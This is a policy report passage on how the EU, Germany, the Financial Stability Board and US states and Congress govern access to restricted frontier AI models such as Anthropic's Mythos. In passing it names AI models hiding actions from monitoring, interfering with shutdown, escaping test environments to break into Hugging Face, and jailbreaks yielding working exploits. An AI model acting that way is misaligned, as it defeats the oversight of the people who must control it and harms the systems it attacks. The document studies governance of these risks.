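Since August the Commission has been able to examine models on the EU market without waiting for developers to grant access. That power does not extend to using the models for other purposes. ENISA wanted Mythos partly to find flaws in Europe's own systems, but nothing in the AI Act obliges a developer to provide a model for that purpose or to offer it to European organisations such as hospitals. The Commission also gains little leverage by threatening to restrict a model's sale when Europeans are asking for more access to it. If the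 US government forbids a model's export, EU law cannot make an American company violate the ban.

The European Commission's main answer to this problem is its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the plan contains nine measures, including ones on testing models, getting access to them and handling software flaws, but no new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) concluded that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access.

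That judgement is fair about the short term, but one part of the plan could matter. White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, quotes Sioli telling the Parliament on 14 July that the plan offered a "blueprint" for organising access, including the choice of trusted users. If developers accept it, which would be voluntary, the EU would have some say in which Europeans receive a restricted model, as the US government already does for Americans.

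Anthropic did not seem to feel much pressure at the same hearing. The committee had asked for its head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. He said Anthropic was working with the US government on a framework that would give customers and governments more predictable access. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak told Politico afterwards that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

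The EU does not need anyone's permission to test open-weight models. According to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), ENISA is testing a couple from China. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is studying others on its own secure computers, without having asked the developers for special access. ENISA and the centre are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks. No foreign government can withdraw copies of open models that Europe already has, although these models will not give Europe the latest hacking abilities.

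### Germany's new institute

Germany decided on 8 June to set up an AI security institute modelled on the British one. According to LawAI (2026), a legal think tank, the institute was to start as a "virtual" institution made up of staff at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. By early August this initial group was operating and exchanging technical information with Britain, France and the AI Office.

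LawAI argues that an EU member still needs such a body even though the Commission can now compel access, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state, while the AI Office looks at risks to the EU as a whole. Without its own testers, Germany would depend on whatever partners abroad chose to share.

Most of the important decisions are still open. The government's first decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but officials have since hinted at a broader remit. The institute has no permanent legal form or location, though Berlin, Bonn, Munich and the Saarland are under consideration. Pay may be the most serious difficulty. AISI has £66 million a year and can pay more than the rest of the British civil service, while ordinary German public salaries are far below what AI companies offer. LawAI suggests setting up the institute as a state-owned company,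 which Parliament could exempt from the usual pay limits.

LawAI also worries about the institute's hosts, which include the Federal Network Agency. The agency is now central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany and can ask the Commission to act against a developer. A company that shares an unfinished model with the institute might fear that what it discloses will be used as evidence against it. LawAI therefore wants the institute to pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. British ministers have a similar concern about how a regulator would affect AISI's access to models.

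ENISA's experience is only mildly reassuring on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given it their models even though it supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic did so after the enforcement powers began. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months earlier. An institute like AISI needs models before their release, and nobody has reported that either company gives ENISA access that early.

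## The Financial Stability Board and other international bodies

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model on the EU market, but most countries have no such power. Some have instead raised the problem in international financial bodies, including the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Since April 2026, these bodies have exchanged information and told banks to prepare. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to make the safe release of models a global priority.

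### Why finance reacted early

Banks around the world run much of the same software and depend on the same few cloud companies. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these shared systems can use it against many banks at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) consider such attacks a bigger threat to financial stability than any new kind of attack that AI might make possible. They wrote the paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in crisis.

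Old systems add to the danger. Some bank software is written in languages that few human attackers know, which used to give it a little protection, but AI models can read those languages too. Intruders are also getting faster. Adrian and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to get from one machine to others on the same network, 65% less than a year earlier. Banks cannot speed up their repairs as easily. Regulators require them to test and validate changes to their systems, which prevents accidents but can delay defences, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

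A bank also depends on its customers' trust in its records. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, describes a worst case from the British government's register of national risks, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

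Banks could run into trouble even if nobody attacks them, because repairing software flaws can itself break something. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports that almost 20 critical flaws were published daily after 1 April, compared with about 10 a day in 2022–25. AI may have contributed to the increase, but there is also more software and more people searching it for flaws. In his July *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) warned the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that installing so many fixes so quickly could cause errors and outages across connected systems.

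All this describes what could happen. Martin reported on 1 September that nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws.

### Mythos at the April meetings

Finance also reacted early because its officials were already due to meet. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the following week finance ministers, central bankers and regulators were in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. The model dominated their conversations instead, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

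Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". At Columbia University that week, he said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, expected the subject to be essential to the international agenda for months. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for acting responsibly but said she did not think any governance framework existed for such models.

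Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and chair of the FSB committee that monitors risks, was calmer. He told reporters, "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis". Officials still had to work out how serious this risk was compared with others, such as private credit.

That was hard to do without the model, and most European regulators had not been able to test it. The heads of large American banks, by contrast, confirmed during the week that they were already working with it, and the US Treasury Secretary had called in Wall Street's leaders to discuss the model's findings. A senior executive at a large bank in Europe told the Financial Times that the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. AISI published its first results that same week, which gave officials some independent evidence, though it concerned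 simulated company networks rather than banks.

Some officials wanted a coordinated international response, but some regulators doubted that one was possible because relations between governments were so poor. Bailey was unsure when to introduce rules. He said that rules introduced too early might miss their target and distort the technology, but that it might be out of control if regulators waited too long.

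### What the FSB has done since April

FSB representatives discussed Mythos at a meeting the same week. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the board was gathering what its members knew and planned to share it with its wider network of regulators and central banks. Macklem said the aim was for everybody to have the right information. Some members knew much more than others, and one worry at the meeting was that financial systems outside the US were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model.

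On 18 May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, at Bailey's request, would brief the FSB's member finance ministries and central banks on what Mythos Preview could do and which weaknesses it had found in the financial system. Reuters could not verify the plan (Palyekar, *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*), and neither side had given a date. It is unclear whether the briefing took place. Bailey's July letter and the FSB's August press release describe the board's work on frontier AI but do not mention a briefing.

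Even a full briefing would have left the officials dependent on what Anthropic chose to tell them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* points out that the briefing would not settle who could use the model, although supervisors would be raising their requests for access together for the first time, rather than country by country. Some wanted to use the model directly, and others through an arrangement run by regulators. In late May, London South East, a financial news site, quoted Andrew Bailey as saying that access was "very important" given the risks. Anthropic was not entirely free to grant these requests, because by mid-May it had promised the White House not to distribute the model any further, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. If so, the promise did not last long, because Anthropic expanded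 Project Glasswing on 2 June.

The FSB's main publication on AI since then is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft that it opened for comment on 10 June. It offers financial firms 12 practices to choose from, most of them about using AI safely inside the firm, such as making someone accountable for it, checking the data, and keeping humans in charge of important decisions. The eleventh, which is the most relevant to Mythos, suggests that firms include AI-enabled attacks in their security exercises, share relevant information, and use AI tools for defence where appropriate. The twelfth covers dependence on outside suppliers.

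The FSB had promised this report before Mythos Preview existed, and Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* notes that the board did not develop the practices in response to the recent risks from frontier models. Bailey's letter says the practice on cyber risk includes some early lessons from those risks. The draft advises firms that have AI tools, so it offers little guidance on how a bank without access to the best tool for finding its own flaws could get it.

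Bailey directly addressed the release of AI models in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB published on 31 August. In its accompanying press release, the Financial Stability Board (2026) called frontier AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern about the technology. Bailey's two previous letters focused on other subjects, such as the Middle East and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

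In the letter, Bailey warned that many countries still lack safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models. He wrote that supporting safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority, as quoted in Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). He also told firms to plan for attacks that hit several of them at once and to make sure they could rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. The FSB is studying how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence.

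The letter did not propose a procedure for releasing models or name a body to run one. The FSB promised only to look at what it could do within its financial policy mandate. The day after the letter came out, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only.

### Sharing flaws when China and Russia are members

The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China and Russia. Anthropic's terms bar firms in both countries from using its models. If it gave the whole board details of an unpatched flaw, the Chinese and Russian governments would receive them too. Both governments run large hacking operations, as do several others on the board.

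Aldasoro and colleagues accept that geopolitics limits cooperation on sharing some information, such as threat intelligence. This limit is less serious because central banks rarely need the technical details. If a model finds a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, its maintainers have to fix it, and telling 24 finance ministries beforehand would add people who could leak it without helping with the fix. A supervisor needs to know roughly how many urgent fixes are coming, which kinds of systems they affect and how long banks will have to install them. A developer could share all of that with China's central bank without helping anyone break in.

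Smaller groups can share more sensitive information. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on 22 June urging leaders to patch faster and reduce the number of systems open to attack. But a small group leaves out most of the banks that use the same software.

### The G7, the AI institutes and the UN

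The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies that excludes China and Russia. On 19 May, its finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to share more information, identify best practices, better prepare the financial sector and map the cyber risks from AI models. As Aldasoro and colleagues describe them, these commitments concern preparation and do not cover who should get a restricted model. The Bank of England and the US Treasury also co-chair a G7 group of cyber experts. Bailey told Parliament in July that the group planned to speed up and expand its work on AI over the coming months.

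Two other forums cover more than finance. The UK, the US, the EU and seven other governments launched an international network of AI institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to make their results easier to compare. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both forums could help countries agree on what to test and how to interpret the results, but they have no power over developers, so each government still has to obtain the model on its own.

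The financial bodies have more influence over banks than over AI companies. The FSB's members are the authorities that write and enforce financial rules in their own countries, so a bank that ignores the FSB may get the same advice from its own supervisor. British banks received it in May, when the UK authorities issued their statement. The FSB also reviews how well its members protect their financial systems against cyberattacks and is updating its principles on the subject. The IMF can examine a country's defences in its regular assessments and help train the country's supervisors.

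None of this applies to Anthropic or OpenAI, which are not banks. FSB recommendations cannot oblige them to provide a model, admit a foreign bank to a partner programme or report a flaw. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of frontier AI as "largely voluntary and developer-led", and argue that developers' own policies cannot replace internationally coordinated oversight where financial stability is at stake.

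### The case for shared access and the risk in it

The economic case for an international access arrangement is that many firms use the same systems. A bank that finds a flaw in shared software pays for the search, but every other user benefits from the repair. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms left to themselves will therefore search too little, and that this justifies coordinated scanning. They also suggest that the operators of the most important payment and trading systems could help test new models before release.

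Poorer countries have the most to gain from wider access. Adrian and colleagues note that banks there use the same software as banks elsewhere but have fewer people to defend it, and that they often buy specialised programs from small vendors that are slow to issue fixes. If only American firms have the model, fixes to Linux or a web browser will still reach these banks eventually, but those firms are unlikely to scan a small foreign vendor's payment software. Because computing power is scarce, Adrian and colleagues want such vendors to get priority in using frontier models.

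The European Systemic Risk Board warns that Europeans cannot take access to these models for granted and that it could become a source of geopolitical leverage. The Board published this warning in July, soon after the US had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

The security objection to wider access is that each new user adds an account that could be stolen, and a government agency might pass the model to its country's spies. Bailey, who has pressed hard for wider access, told Parliament that some restriction is an important part of managing the risk. Monitoring users would help, but a foreign central bank may not want an American company to watch it search for vulnerabilities in its payment system, and agreeing on terms could take months, as it did for ENISA.

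Countries could share test results instead of the model. Adrian and colleagues want evaluations that are more comparable across countries. In July, Bailey wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank of England had called for stronger international coordination of testing before wider deployment. Sharing results carries much less risk than sharing the model, because one trusted institute could run the tests and tell the others how dangerous the model is. A bank supervisor in Brazil would learn from the results what to expect, but not what flaws a Brazilian bank's software has.

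A scanning service like Anthropic's, which returns findings and patches without giving direct access to Mythos 5, would come closer to that. An international version, perhaps with central banks choosing which systems to scan first, would avoid most of the risk of theft and misuse. But banks would have to show their code to an American company, and the US government could still cut the service off. Countries could rely on it only if the US government promised to keep it open, and the FSB cannot make that promise for it. The US Treasury could at least propose it, since it sits on the FSB, co-chairs the G7's cyber expert group and runs the American clearinghouse for software flaws.

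## Laws that bind developers: US states and Congress

The US government has dealt with restricted releases mostly by making requests, but three states have passed laws that frontier developers must obey. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but none gives an official the power to delay a release. Several bills in Congress would create that power at federal level, and some would override the state laws.

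### What the three state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to an amendment that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois also used the California law as a model.

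The laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any such developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever its offices are. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

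California's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. The developer must also follow its framework, so the commitments in it are legally binding. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes the developer's risk assessments, including any role outsiders played in them.

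| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
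| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The audits are the main difference between the laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The White House accord of September has produced less than that so far. But an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether its model is safe.

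The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty equals about 80 minutes of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. The laws will probably have more effect through publicity and employees who report problems. California protects whistleblowers, and Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

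### Models for partners and models kept in-house

Under SB 53, releasing a model only to partners generally counts as deploying it. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, so the exception would not have applied, and Anthropic had to publish a report even though the public could not use the model. A developer that sent a model only to AISI for testing would not have to publish a report.

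New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Glasswing included JPMorganChase, which is headquartered in New York, so a similar programme in 2027 would very probably fall under that law too.

The laws also partly cover models that developers use only internally. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must address risks from internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessment of those risks. The Illinois framework must also cover internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. New York's incident reports must specify whether the incident involved internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. But developers don't have to publish a transparency report until they deploy a model, so the public may not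 know that an internal model exists.

None of the laws requires a developer to wait for an answer after filing a document. A developer's own framework could still require it to hold a model back, though Anthropic says its policy did not require this for Mythos Preview.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also fits models like Mythos Preview poorly. It covers harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert help from a model in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not cyber weapons. It includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs the model step by step could therefore cause enormous damage that falls outside the definition.

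### A safeguard failure one week after release

Suppose a large developer gives a new model to 50 partners on 1 February 2027. A week later, one of them finds a jailbreak that makes the model write working exploits it is supposed to refuse. Nobody has used the jailbreak in an attack.

The developer probably doesn't have to report a jailbreak that nobody has exploited to any state. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four things: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An unexploited jailbreak doesn't meet this definition, and New York and Illinois appear to follow the same approach. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul first signed would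 have covered the jailbreak, because it counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident, according to the National Law Review. The amendment replaced that version before it took effect.

Suppose the developer also learns on 8 February that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring, which makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It must report this to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, by 11 February. New York also allows 72 hours, but according to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that spends two weeks investigating could argue that the 72 hours have not begun. The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency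 Services by 23 February. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Developers owe these duties to state officials, so the other 49 partners may not be told. CAISI, the federal body best able to test the failure, would also find out only if the developer chose to tell it. Anthropic promised in June to tell the federal government quickly about serious jailbreaks, and in this example that voluntary promise would do more than any of the three laws.

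### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July. Trahan has criticised the NSA's role in the current framework. The bill would put oversight under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use.

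The Secretary could act if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same thresholds of harm as SB 53 but also counts help with cyber weapons that is not publicly available. An order could apply to everyone or only to particular users or uses, so the Secretary could limit a model to a list of partners.

The process has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. It can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of justifying the order.
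- A final order needs a written finding with reasons, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on fresh findings. The Secretary must publish it, with redactions. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

If the bill had been in force during the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, Commerce would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order and inform Congress within three days. Anthropic would have had a chance to argue that its model gave no help beyond what was publicly available, since weaker models could do the same. But the courts could not have reviewed a provisional order during those 18 days, except on constitutional grounds.

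The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this would have ruled out the June letter, which cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. The bill would also do little about informal pressure, such as the request to OpenAI.

In the example of the 50 partners, the unexploited jailbreak would still not be a reportable incident. But the bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have seven days to tell the government if the jailbreak showed that its last favourable assessment no longer held, and 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. For a confidential release, the developer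 could delay publishing its transparency report but would have to give it to the Under Secretary by the day of the release.

By September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill had gone no further than its referral to two House committees.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate talks

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would require developers to be able to shut their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The model must also be offered to third parties, including through a partner programme, so models used only in-house are exempt.

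The department can use this power only after determining that an incident has occurred, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak alone would not qualify, because the model is doing what a user wants.

Orders under the Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. The company would have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the meantime it would have to obey the order or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act protects developers better on almost every point, although the Kill Switch Act lets them reach a court sooner.

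Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that Lieu and Moran announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the break-in began in a security test. The government could argue that the testing ended when the models left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Like the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, the exclusion leaves room for dispute over whether the law covers the kind of incident that lawmakers wanted to prevent.

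*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Under the bill, developers could challenge a decision in federal court and would be legally required to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The senators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should run the tests. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so the bill might not have covered hacking.

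Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and they doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

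### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order for the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the effort depends on how judges rule.

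Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze in June 2026, in a draft called the Great American AI Act. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would override fewer laws but has no end date. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the act targets.

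The case for one national standard is that a developer should not have to follow several versions of the same rule. For now this burden looks modest, because the three laws are so similar. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. States can also reduce the overlap themselves. New York's new office, for example, can accept federal rules in place of its own for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

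States would lose less under the FRONTIER Act than under a plain freeze, since the bill is stricter than their laws in several ways. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation and count any loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. State attorneys general could sue to enforce its reporting rules. But states would give up the ability to respond if the federal rules turned out to be too weak, and Congress has been slow to agree on anything in this field. Overriding state laws without a federal standard would leave the largest developers with no binding American rules on catastrophic risk.

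### Objections to licensing by statute

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would let the government stop a model but would not require developers to get permission for each release. A full licensing system would require that permission, which raises a constitutional question because American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, meaning government bans on speech before it is heard. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption code as a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

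Supporters of licensing can reply that it regulates what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to permit requirements that do not depend on the content of speech. Under these cases, a licence requirement based on a model's ability to break into computers would have a good chance of being upheld, but one based on the opinions in its answers would not.

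The difficulty is greater for open-weight developers, because releasing weights looks more like publishing than selling access to a service does. If courts applied *Freedman*, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would also be vulnerable, because they can last 45 days without ordinary court review and leave it to the developer to sue.

Another objection is that rules take too long to write. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue the main regulations, and developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first one was licensed. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, mandatory assessments might not start until the middle of 2028. But the government could use the bill's emergency power against a dangerous model while officials were still writing the regulations.

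The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. This is a flaw because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, which only Congress could lower.

Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, since they can afford lawyers and auditors and would help officials write the standards. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act address this by putting the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a small company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but would not need an annual audit or a verifier. This helps with the cost of paperwork, but it would help less if developers had to wait for permission, because a start-up with one product loses all its sales during a delay,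 while Google still has its other businesses.

Smaller companies may not be better off without a statute, though, because a published law would at least set out their obligations, which the current federal framework does not.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could also disrupt businesses that have built a model into their operations, as happened to Legion in June. The Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider such disruption when they write the rules, and suggests slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version before switching it off. The June export controls included no such steps.

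## How the responses compare, and whether voluntary arrangements have worked

In early December 2026 the UK, the US federal government, the EU and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had these powers over a frontier model:

| | See it | Test it | Choose its users | Stop its release | Are findings published? | Can a developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No | No | Often | There is no binding decision to appeal |
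| US federal government | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Jointly with the developer, or through export licences | In effect, through export controls | Rarely, for American models | Not under the executive order, and hardly at all under export controls |
| EU | By law, if the model is on the EU market | By law, if the model is on the EU market | No | By law, within the EU | None so far | Yes, by replying to the findings and then in the EU courts |
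| FSB | No | No | No | No | General advice only | There is no binding decision to appeal |

Only the US has taken a model off the market. It used export controls, which Congress did not design for approving AI models, and it could do so because the developers are American. The EU has the most extensive formal powers, but they apply only within its own market.

A voluntary arrangement can give a developer less protection than a binding law, because a government that only makes requests takes no decision that a court could review. OpenAI therefore had nothing to challenge when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The European Commission, by contrast, must hear a developer before fining it.

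AISI, a research body with no legal powers, has published the most about these models. Its findings are its main way of influencing others. The US gave a leading role to the NSA, which keeps most of its work secret.

Under a voluntary arrangement worth relying on, evaluators should get models early and officials should learn of problems quickly. Developers and officials should choose partners by public criteria and treat similar companies alike, and allies should be able to count on access.

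### Timely access for evaluators

Until September, evaluators had better access than critics of voluntary testing tend to suggest. AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview the week after Anthropic announced the model. AISI also found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 early enough for OpenAI to work on them before launch, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview well before the June export controls, so fear of similar controls cannot explain all of this cooperation.

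But AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited from the spring until September for access to any Mythos model. American evaluators seem to have done better. The NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

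Nobody outside the government can say how complete those reviews are. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing. No large American developer is publicly known to have refused a US government test outright, but a refusal could easily have stayed secret.

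### Prompt reports of problems

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the July break-ins from their test environments before they told the public, although no enforceable EU power required them to at the time. This counts in favour of voluntary reporting. But the companies were less forthcoming about the details a regulator would need, and the Commission later found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests.

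A developer also has to notice a problem before it can report it. In August, OpenAI said in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack of Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A legal deadline for reporting would not have fixed slow monitoring. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and officials reportedly heard about it from Amazon. This suggests that outside testers can matter as much as a developer's duty to report.

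All of this evidence comes from problems that somebody disclosed, and the record would look the same if developers had kept other incidents to themselves. The state laws that set reporting deadlines will reduce this uncertainty only a little, because they probably don't cover a jailbreak that nobody has exploited.

### Known criteria for choosing partners

Companies have become more open about how they choose users. OpenAI checks the identity of people who apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has taken applications at three levels since October. Both still choose some users by hand for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, at first limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

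Hand-picking partners was defensible in April, because Anthropic believed it had little time and writing fair criteria for every hospital and power company would have used some of it up. That excuse is weaker eight months later, particularly for the US government, which has been clearing partners since June without publishing any criteria. A rejected organisation cannot tell whether it failed a security check, does work that officials consider unimportant, or lacks the right contacts.

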